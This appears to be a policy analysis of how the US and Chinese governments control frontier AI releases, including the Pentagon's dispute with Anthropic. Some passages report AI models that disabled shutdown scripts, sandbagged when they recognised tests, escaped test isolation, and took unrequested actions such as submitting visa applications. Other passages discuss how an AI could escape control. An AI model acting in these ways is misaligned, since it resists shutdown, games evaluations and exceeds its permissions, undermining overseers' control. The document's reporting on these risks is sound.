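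The force has 120 days to report to Trump. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says that the report must cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible consequences of too much regulation. The charter reportedly raises the question of whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton spoke in favour of stronger reporting on 17 October, after news that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports.

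A reporting duty would be weaker than release control, since a laboratory could still release a model without permission. But it would help officials decide when to use the powers they already have.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says it coordinates the department's criminal and civil AI cases and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The task force focuses mainly on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and gets no new power over releases.

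Clayton's report should arrive in the first half of February 2027, about a month after the Congress elected in November 2026 takes office. The elections don't change the president's powers under export law, and he can veto a bill that would restrict them. But the new members will decide who chairs the committees that question officials and whether to fund those officials' requests. Kessler's bureau, for example, wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. A congressional majority that dislikes private letters to individual companies could make some of that money depend on published rules. At Kessler's hearing, members of both parties criticised the way the bureau works.

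### The case for a government gate

The main argument for letting the government hold back a model is that developers don't bear all the harm that misuse causes. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the losses fall on the hospital and its patients, while the developer keeps the revenue from releasing the model early.

Suppose releasing a model a month sooner earns a company $100 million and carries a 1% chance of enabling attacks that cost other people $20 billion. The expected harm is $200 million, but if the company expects to pay for only 5% of it, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected cost is $10 million. It would release the model, even though the public would be better off if it waited. Competition makes this worse, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

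These figures are invented, and they leave out benefits that the developer doesn't capture either. Defenders use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. According to InfoQ (2026), Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Each week without access delays some of that work, so a government that looked only at misuse would hold models back for too long.

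The argument also assumes that officials can judge the risk better than the company can. They have intelligence about foreign hackers that no laboratory has, and they don't profit from a launch. On the public evidence, though, officials used the June order to withdraw a model over a capability that several other models also had. The argument is therefore a good reason for some government control over releases, but it gives little reason to trust the current system. Anthropic took a similar position, opposing the order while saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

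### Objections and replies

Critics call the current system arbitrary. Commerce restricted two Anthropic models over a capability that other models shared, and it never published the standard it had applied. Defenders of the administration can reply that dangerous capabilities arrive faster than Congress writes laws, and that GPT-5.6, a model of similar strength, also had to wait. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The need to act quickly is a good reason to stop a model for a few days while experts examine it, but a much weaker reason for not stating the conditions for its return, which officials had over two weeks to write.

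A better reason for the secrecy is that if the government published its cyber tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry officials most. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long they have and what they conclude. Lutnick's letter didn't give even Anthropic specific reasons, though the company needed them to fix the problem.

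Favouritism is a more serious worry, because officials who approve customers one by one can reward friends and punish critics. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk months earlier, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting the company. There is some evidence against this. OpenAI, which had a classified agreement with the Pentagon, also had to limit its launch, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release as soon as possible. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after Fable 5 had launched. The difference could reflect a grudge, or just that the jailbreak came to light after Fable 5 was on sale.

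Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and that would be a problem even if every official involved had acted honestly. A later administration could use the same private letters against a laboratory that supported its opponents, which is a mild form of concentration of power.

A different objection is that the government is guarding against the wrong danger, or at least only one of several. The June order's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that tended to deceive its operators but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, in the sense of making systems act on human values, towards security against outside threats.

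The dangers of misuse and loss of control overlap. An AI system would probably need to break into computers to escape its operators' control, so a cyber test should catch many of the models that could escape. The science council's study of model control may widen the scope of testing further. But a test for loss of control would have to examine what a model does without anyone asking, whereas misuse tests examine what an outsider can get it to do.

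Release controls can also come too late. The visa applications came from agents in testing, and a laboratory can run a dangerous model internally for months before it plans a release. The June order lets developers consult the government about models still under development, but they choose whether and when to do so.

### What a rule-bound gate would need

The questions from the House members, and the gaps that lawyers found in Lutnick's letters, give a fairly clear picture of what was missing. A gate with proper rules would need at least:

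- A threshold that developers can understand in advance, even if the exact tests stay classified.
- A comparison with models that are already available, including open-weight ones. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find.
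- A named official who makes the decision, with advice from a testing body that has enough staff and money to do the work.
- Written reasons, a deadline, a chance for the developer to fix the problem first, and stated conditions for lifting a restriction.
- An appeal to someone outside the department that made the decision.
- An emergency power that expires after a short period, perhaps two weeks, unless officials can meet the full standard.
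- Tests for loss of control, and access to powerful models that laboratories use internally.

Having to test every frontier model by a deadline would strain CAISI's $10 million budget, and companies would spend more time on appeals and paperwork. Detailed thresholds can also go out of date within months, so officials would need to revise them often.

The Commerce Department could take a first step without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish its technical criteria in a temporary category of the export control list, so that every developer would at least face the same rule. But export law restricts foreigners' access. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have let it keep serving Fable 5 to every American, including criminals. Export law also doesn't fit dangers that come from the model itself rather than from its users. Controlling releases to address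 these risks would need a new statute.

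## How the Chinese state directs its AI companies

China already has a published rule requiring companies to get approval before they offer an AI service to the public, but the tests mostly cover political and offensive content. The rule is only one of the ways the state influences AI companies, which it mostly doesn't own.

### Influence without ownership

China's leadership sets the general direction through plans. When it names a technology as a priority, ministries, banks and cities direct money and permits towards it, and local officials who deliver results improve their chances of promotion. Licensing affects companies more directly, because they can't legally serve the public without a licence.

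The Communist Party also operates inside companies. Its rules call for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires employers to accommodate it. In a private company the party committee rarely picks products, but officials use it to pass on priorities and hear about problems. There is little public evidence about how much influence these committees have at frontier laboratories.

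A state body can also buy a golden share, a tiny stake that carries special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of the three seats on its board. The US government got no board seat with its much larger stake in Intel.

Officials can also give a company instructions by phone or by summoning its managers. These instructions are hard to document because nobody publishes them. A company that needs licences from the same officials has good reason to comply.

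These tools don't turn the industry into one coordinated project. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of the official registry of AI services, concludes that private companies drive development, that frontier developers are pursuing specialised models instead of all scaling up in the same way, and that local governments use fiscal incentives to compete for companies.

### Registering a chatbot

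The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require approval for services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities". In practice, this includes almost any chatbot open to the public. AppInChina, which sells help with the approval process, says in its guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that a company must complete a filing if it trained, fine-tuned or runs its own model, but need only register with a local office if it builds an app on someone else's filed model.

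By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed a filing and 481 a registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). Four months later, AppInChina reported 988 filings and 598 registrations, so the regulator was accepting about 48 filings a month. Foreign companies also need approval. Apple received it for its AI service on iPhones in July and on tablets and laptops in November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026).

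For a filing, the company tests its own model and submits the results, with details of its training data, to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials there can run their own tests before the national office decides. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the standard behind the tests. The 2024 version listed 31 risks in five groups:

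- Content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, extremism and pornography (eight risks).
- Discrimination (nine).
- Commercial violations, such as theft of trade secrets (five).
- Violations of people's rights, such as their privacy (seven).
- Unreliable answers in specialised uses such as medicine (two).

A company had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. It also needed 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second, so a company couldn't pass with a model that refused everything.

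None of the five groups covers help with biological weapons, skill at hacking, or what an AI system does without instructions. Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, say the Measures are aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content. A model could pass easily and still be very dangerous. But the regulator now has staff, procedures and several years of practice in examining models before launch, and it could add tests for dangerous capabilities without building a new system.

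The political tests also affect what Chinese officials mean when they promise safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for both protection from accidents and the security of party rule. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of this approach to safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies, and that the party's goals constrain companies and scientists.

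The regulator can take down services that skip the filing, and app stores have to check for it. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, also mentions that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, was criminally prosecuted over pornographic output.

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (full text in AGORA) leave a bigger gap for severe risks because they don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in China. As in the US, the state may therefore hear nothing about a model that a laboratory only runs internally.

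### Later rules

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a clause on AI for the first time, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research and to improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and oversight. It gives regulators a basis for future rules but sets no threshold for dangerous models.

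Rules on human-like AI services, covering emotional dependence and manipulation, followed on 15 July. They ban virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. They also require a security assessment for companion services with a million registered users, according to Chambers.

Chinese guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 name "operational loss of control" as a risk. They call for developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and for users to keep the final decision. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, said would be the first in the world.

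The broadest official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee, TC260, has updated every year since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Version 2.0, of September 2025, introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious". According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on how intelligent a system is and on where and how widely people use it. Version 2.0 also added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles.

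The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, stresses that version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework isn't binding but may preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to keep its influence without rushing into new laws.

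TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes dangerous behaviour in much more detail. The committee cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of isolation into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself, because the technology might then develop faster than people can foresee or control. But the framework makes innovation and development the "first priority", and companies are not legally required to heed its warnings.

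### Controls on models leaving the country

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls on 23 AI technologies. In the reading of ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights or core know-how of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- The company used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. The largest Chinese training runs so far used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that.
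- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Four Chinese models did.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the licence would apply to models trained on "important data", which the regulator defines broadly. The draft would also ban some exports outright. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says these include AI tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

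Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, since the ministry doesn't count such use as an export. Lutnick did count it as an export in his June letter to Anthropic. Beijing also published its thresholds in advance and took comments for a month, which the US Commerce Department did not do. Technology that is already public is exempt, and exporters of open-source AI are to get simpler procedures such as automatic licences.

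But companies had to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement, before anyone had commented on the proposed controls. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with state television. In ChinaTalk's view, the government is using registration to gather data before it decides what to license. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls themselves as a proposal.

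Some companies changed their products before the proposed export ban was final. Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

The draft probably wasn't the only reason. Z.ai had already delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 in August and offered its most sensitive hacking features only to vetted partners. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes a Concordia researcher who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Alibaba may also want customers to pay for its best model. Still, within weeks of the draft, three large developers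 moved in the direction the government wanted, which suggests it can influence models without a final rule.

Beijing also has reasons to keep open weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* mentions goodwill abroad, business for Chinese cloud companies and pressure on expensive American rivals. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests a compromise in which officials would apply different rules to different levels of risk.

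### AI Plus and the five-year plan

In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published the "AI Plus" plan for adding AI to existing activities. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for over 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It gives no clear method for measuring this, so a city could probably report success by counting fairly trivial uses.

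The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, builds on this. In its recommendations for the plan, the party called for carrying out AI Plus across the economy, making breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, improving the supply of computing power and data, and strengthening AI governance.

### Does Beijing want general AI or wide use?

Some analysts think China's leaders intend to get artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the US does. Others think the leaders mainly want factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI.

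AI Plus is the best evidence that Beijing wants AI to be widely used, because its targets measure adoption across users and sectors, not progress towards AGI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise found that Beijing had put growing emphasis on economic applications and self-sufficiency since the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, interprets Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 as showing that he considers AI transformative but not an end in itself.

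People who think the Chinese government wants AGI can point to the official summary of an April 2023 meeting of the party's Politburo, which stressed developing "general artificial intelligence". Six provincial-level governments, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, have also issued policies on AGI or large models, according to the talk *AI Policy in China*. Leading companies have large ambitions. Alibaba, for example, said in September 2026 that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

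The official statements are weaker evidence than they look, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot. A company's ambition to build AGI doesn't prove that the government shares it either. Better evidence would be a decision to give one or two laboratories a large share of the country's scarce chips, even if that left fewer for wider use. There is no public sign of such a decision, although a secret military programme would leave few signs. On balance, the evidence suggests that current policy aims mainly at wide use of AI, and that officials permit and sometimes encourage work on AGI.

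A government focus mainly on using AI in factories would reduce the risk less than one might expect. DeepSeek or Alibaba could still build a dangerous general system, and AI Plus would give that system many places to act.

### Limits on staff, deals and chips

Bloomberg reported in 2026 that staff doing important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official permission to travel abroad. Officials reportedly choose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, not only their rank or employer. The report, which appears in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, relies on unnamed sources, and neither company commented. Bloomberg later reported that by late September the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, as summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує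 виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

The state has also restricted what owners can sell. Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing made the companies undo the deal and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during its investigation. According to ChinaTalk, the proposed export controls would require a licence for such a sale even if the company had moved abroad.

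Pressure to use domestic chips can slow a laboratory down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, but technical problems forced it to return to Nvidia chips for training. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that President Trump has since claimed Beijing mostly refuses to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own". Trump has an interest in blaming Beijing for weak sales, but Chinese chipmakers have gained market share. They hold 41% of the domestic AI chip market, according to industry figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

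The travel limits should make it harder for foreign companies to hire away people who know a laboratory's secrets. They may also reduce contact between Chinese engineers and foreign safety researchers, and they make it harder for a worried employee to leave the country and speak freely.

### What Chinese institutions do about severe risks

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks in July 2025. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider harm to society. For each danger, developers are to set a "red line" that a model must not cross and a lower "yellow line" that calls for stronger safeguards. Shanghai researchers then tested recent models for dangers such as cyberattacks, self-replication and deception. They found that none had crossed a red line, but couldn't rule out that most had crossed the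 yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Those results are now too old to be a good guide to current models.

The laboratory has a link to official policy. Its director chairs a new working group on AI safety standards, according to AI Safety in China. One of its researchers, Wang Yingchun, described version 2.0 of the official framework as a "major leap" towards keeping technology under human control, China Daily reported.

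Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of its survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, on 14 July. It also runs a platform that monitors frontier models from Chinese and foreign developers. Concordia's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reports that in May safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and that by August the platform's risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Such scores rise as models become more capable, even if safeguards stay the same, so the increase doesn't show that developers had become more careless.

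State-affiliated institutes assess companies too, but participation is voluntary. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how one of them, CAICT, invited companies to sign up for its 2026 tests. AI Safety in China reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

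Official concern has grown since then. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Officials are acting on this concern through the agent guidelines and the standard now in preparation, but China still has no public requirement to test unreleased frontier models for loss of control.

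### Could a one-party state stop a dangerous project more easily?

Beijing could probably stop a laboratory simply by ordering it to. The party controls the regulator, the police and the courts, and a company has little hope of winning a case against a central ministry. Beijing undid a $2 billion deal by a company that had already left the country.

The US government can also act quickly, as it did with Anthropic in June. The main difference is that the Chinese state can then keep a project closed with less resistance from courts, legislators and the press.

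But the power to halt dangerous projects helps only if officials learn of the danger in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing would halt 95% of the dangerous projects it learned of in time, but would learn of only 40% in time. It would stop 38% of all dangerous projects. A government that learned of 70% in time and halted 70% of those would stop 49%.

Companies register models shortly before launch, so registration reveals little about models in internal use. The CAC's provincial branches see filings first, and they work alongside local governments that compete for AI companies and sometimes invest in them. A local official who reports that a prominent company has built something dangerous may be blamed for it, and the area may lose jobs, tax revenue and prestige. A company that reports its own problem risks losing approval. Companies and local officials therefore both have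 a reason to understate problems when they report to the level above them.

In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. Central investigators later found the reprimand improper. The central government had ample power to act against the outbreak, but local officials had suppressed one of the early warnings. The case shows how incentives can lead officials to suppress warnings. It doesn't show how often this would happen with AI, because an AI laboratory has far fewer staff than a hospital and they are easier to monitor.

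An independent regulator could help, but *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that regulatory independence isn't really a goal in China's political system. Beijing has other sources of information. Party committees can report from inside companies, and the CAC has reportedly examined whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. State agencies also publicly warned about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, in March 2026.

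Some of the best information about Chinese models comes from outside the official hierarchy, because foreigners can examine open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get around a test environment, and no Chinese official could have suppressed that finding. If Chinese companies now withhold the weights of their strongest models, criminals will find it harder to misuse them, but the Chinese government will also lose some of these independent checks.

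To stop a project, officials must both know about it and want to stop it. Beijing's best-known interventions, over Manus and staff travel, were meant to keep technology in the country. They show that Beijing can overrule a company, but there is no public case of it halting a frontier model because the model might escape control.

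## Who sets the limits on military use: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Unlike Chinese AI companies, American ones have a real chance of beating their government in court. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts in 2026, winning in one and losing in the other. The dispute is over who decides what an army may do with a model it buys. The developer can set limits in the contract, the commander can insist on deciding alone within the law, or the legislature can write rules that bind both.

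### Anthropic's two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed, drawing on emails and sworn statements from both sides.

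Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms that limit what customers may do with a model, gave the military more freedom than other customers. The Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a person making the decision.

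These two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't change or switch off a model that the military had already installed. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably have found out only if someone told it.

A refusal trained into Claude takes effect while the model is in use, unlike a contract term. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

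### From "any lawful use" to the designation

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which would let the military use Claude for whatever the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of them. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put such a clause in every department contract for AI services.

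Two conversations made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

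The rest happened in under two weeks:

- On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.
- On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
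- On 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation. It relied on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before.
- On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
- On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Lin thought it inconsistent to threaten to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and then call it a danger. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because an army can depend on a product while distrusting the company that makes it. Michael's email is harder to explain, because if he believed that Anthropic might sabotage its own model, a new contract clause would not have made the model safe to use.

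### Why the courts split

Hegseth invoked two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the resulting designations in different courts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in Lin's trial court in California.

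| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | sabotage, maliciously add a function, "or otherwise subvert" | sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |

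Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. In her preliminary ruling in March, she had noted that the government had never before applied this label to a domestic company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By August the government had given up much of its factual case. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war, but the government no longer disputed that the company had no access to installed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

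Lin found that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism, so the punishment violated its First Amendment right to free speech. She also found that the company should have had a chance to respond before being punished. Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors went beyond what the statute allows. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that FASCSA does not require a bad motive. They read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover deliberately training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Claude would refuse something important. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority also accepted that the Pentagon needed a "clean break" because reviewing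 each use of Claude separately would have been slow and uncertain.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She took "otherwise manipulate" to mean hostile or deceptive manipulation, because the statute's list begins with sabotage and malicious additions, and lawyers often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. She warned that, on the majority's reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even a lawful one enforced in good faith. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", as Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports.

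The two rulings on the statutes can both be right because the statutes are worded differently, but the rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused a contract term. Lin pointed out that the two limits had also been in place for years without penalty, and that nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

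The timeline can't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's final refusal or to its public criticism, because both came in the same statement. Michael's memo is better evidence, since it lists both the contract terms and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as reasons for the growing risk. If the company had refused quietly, the Pentagon would probably still have ended the contract, but it seems much less likely that Trump and Hegseth would have used social media to announce a ban before anyone had done the paperwork.

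### A broad reading of "manipulate"

The majority's reasoning could apply to all the leading American developers, not just Anthropic, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and so "manipulate" their products in this sense. It would cover refusals to help build a biological weapon as well as refusals to help with surveillance.

Many ordinary products might qualify too. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would count if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. CCIA, a technology trade association, also objects to the ruling's breadth in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

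The statute also requires the head of the agency to decide in writing, before excluding a supplier, that this is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on both points. If courts keep doing so, the main protection for a developer that trains its models to be safe is that officials don't want to punish it. This could discourage developers from adding safeguards that the military might dislike.

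### The rehearing request

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the petition challenges the court's reading of the statute, the lack of advance notice, the ruling on due process and the finding of no retaliation. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

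Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also improve Anthropic's chances. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though the record of Congress's debates describes a different kind of threat.

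### What the ban does in practice

The surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Contractors can still use Claude in work for other customers, and civilian agencies can still buy it.

The ban's scope is unclear, though. National Law Review gives the example of an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a military contract, which the ban may or may not cover. It predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

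Anthropic has described the damage in different ways. It told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that over a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. But Amodei said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be "unaffected", a statement the D.C. Circuit quoted in its 8 April order refusing to suspend the ban (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The two claims only partly overlap, since Amodei was describing the formal designation and the court filing also covered Hegseth's wider ban. By September Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion.

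The government also kept working with Anthropic. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April. At the time, other parts of the department were under orders to remove Claude.

### What the other companies accepted

Anthropic had been the first frontier laboratory to put its models on the government's classified networks, so the Pentagon needed replacements. OpenAI signed its agreement on the day the deadline expired. By 1 May, eight companies had agreements for the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. All eight agreed to lawful operational use.

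OpenAI agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes but says it kept limits of its own. According to its published account, the military may not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, or let them independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so a later administration could not loosen the limits by changing those laws or policies.

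Most of these limits repeat existing rules, so they add little if those rules are weak. OpenAI's technical terms may matter more. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and the company keeps control of its safeguards. These terms give OpenAI a more direct way to block a particular use than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, they also give the government a stronger argument that OpenAI manipulates its product.

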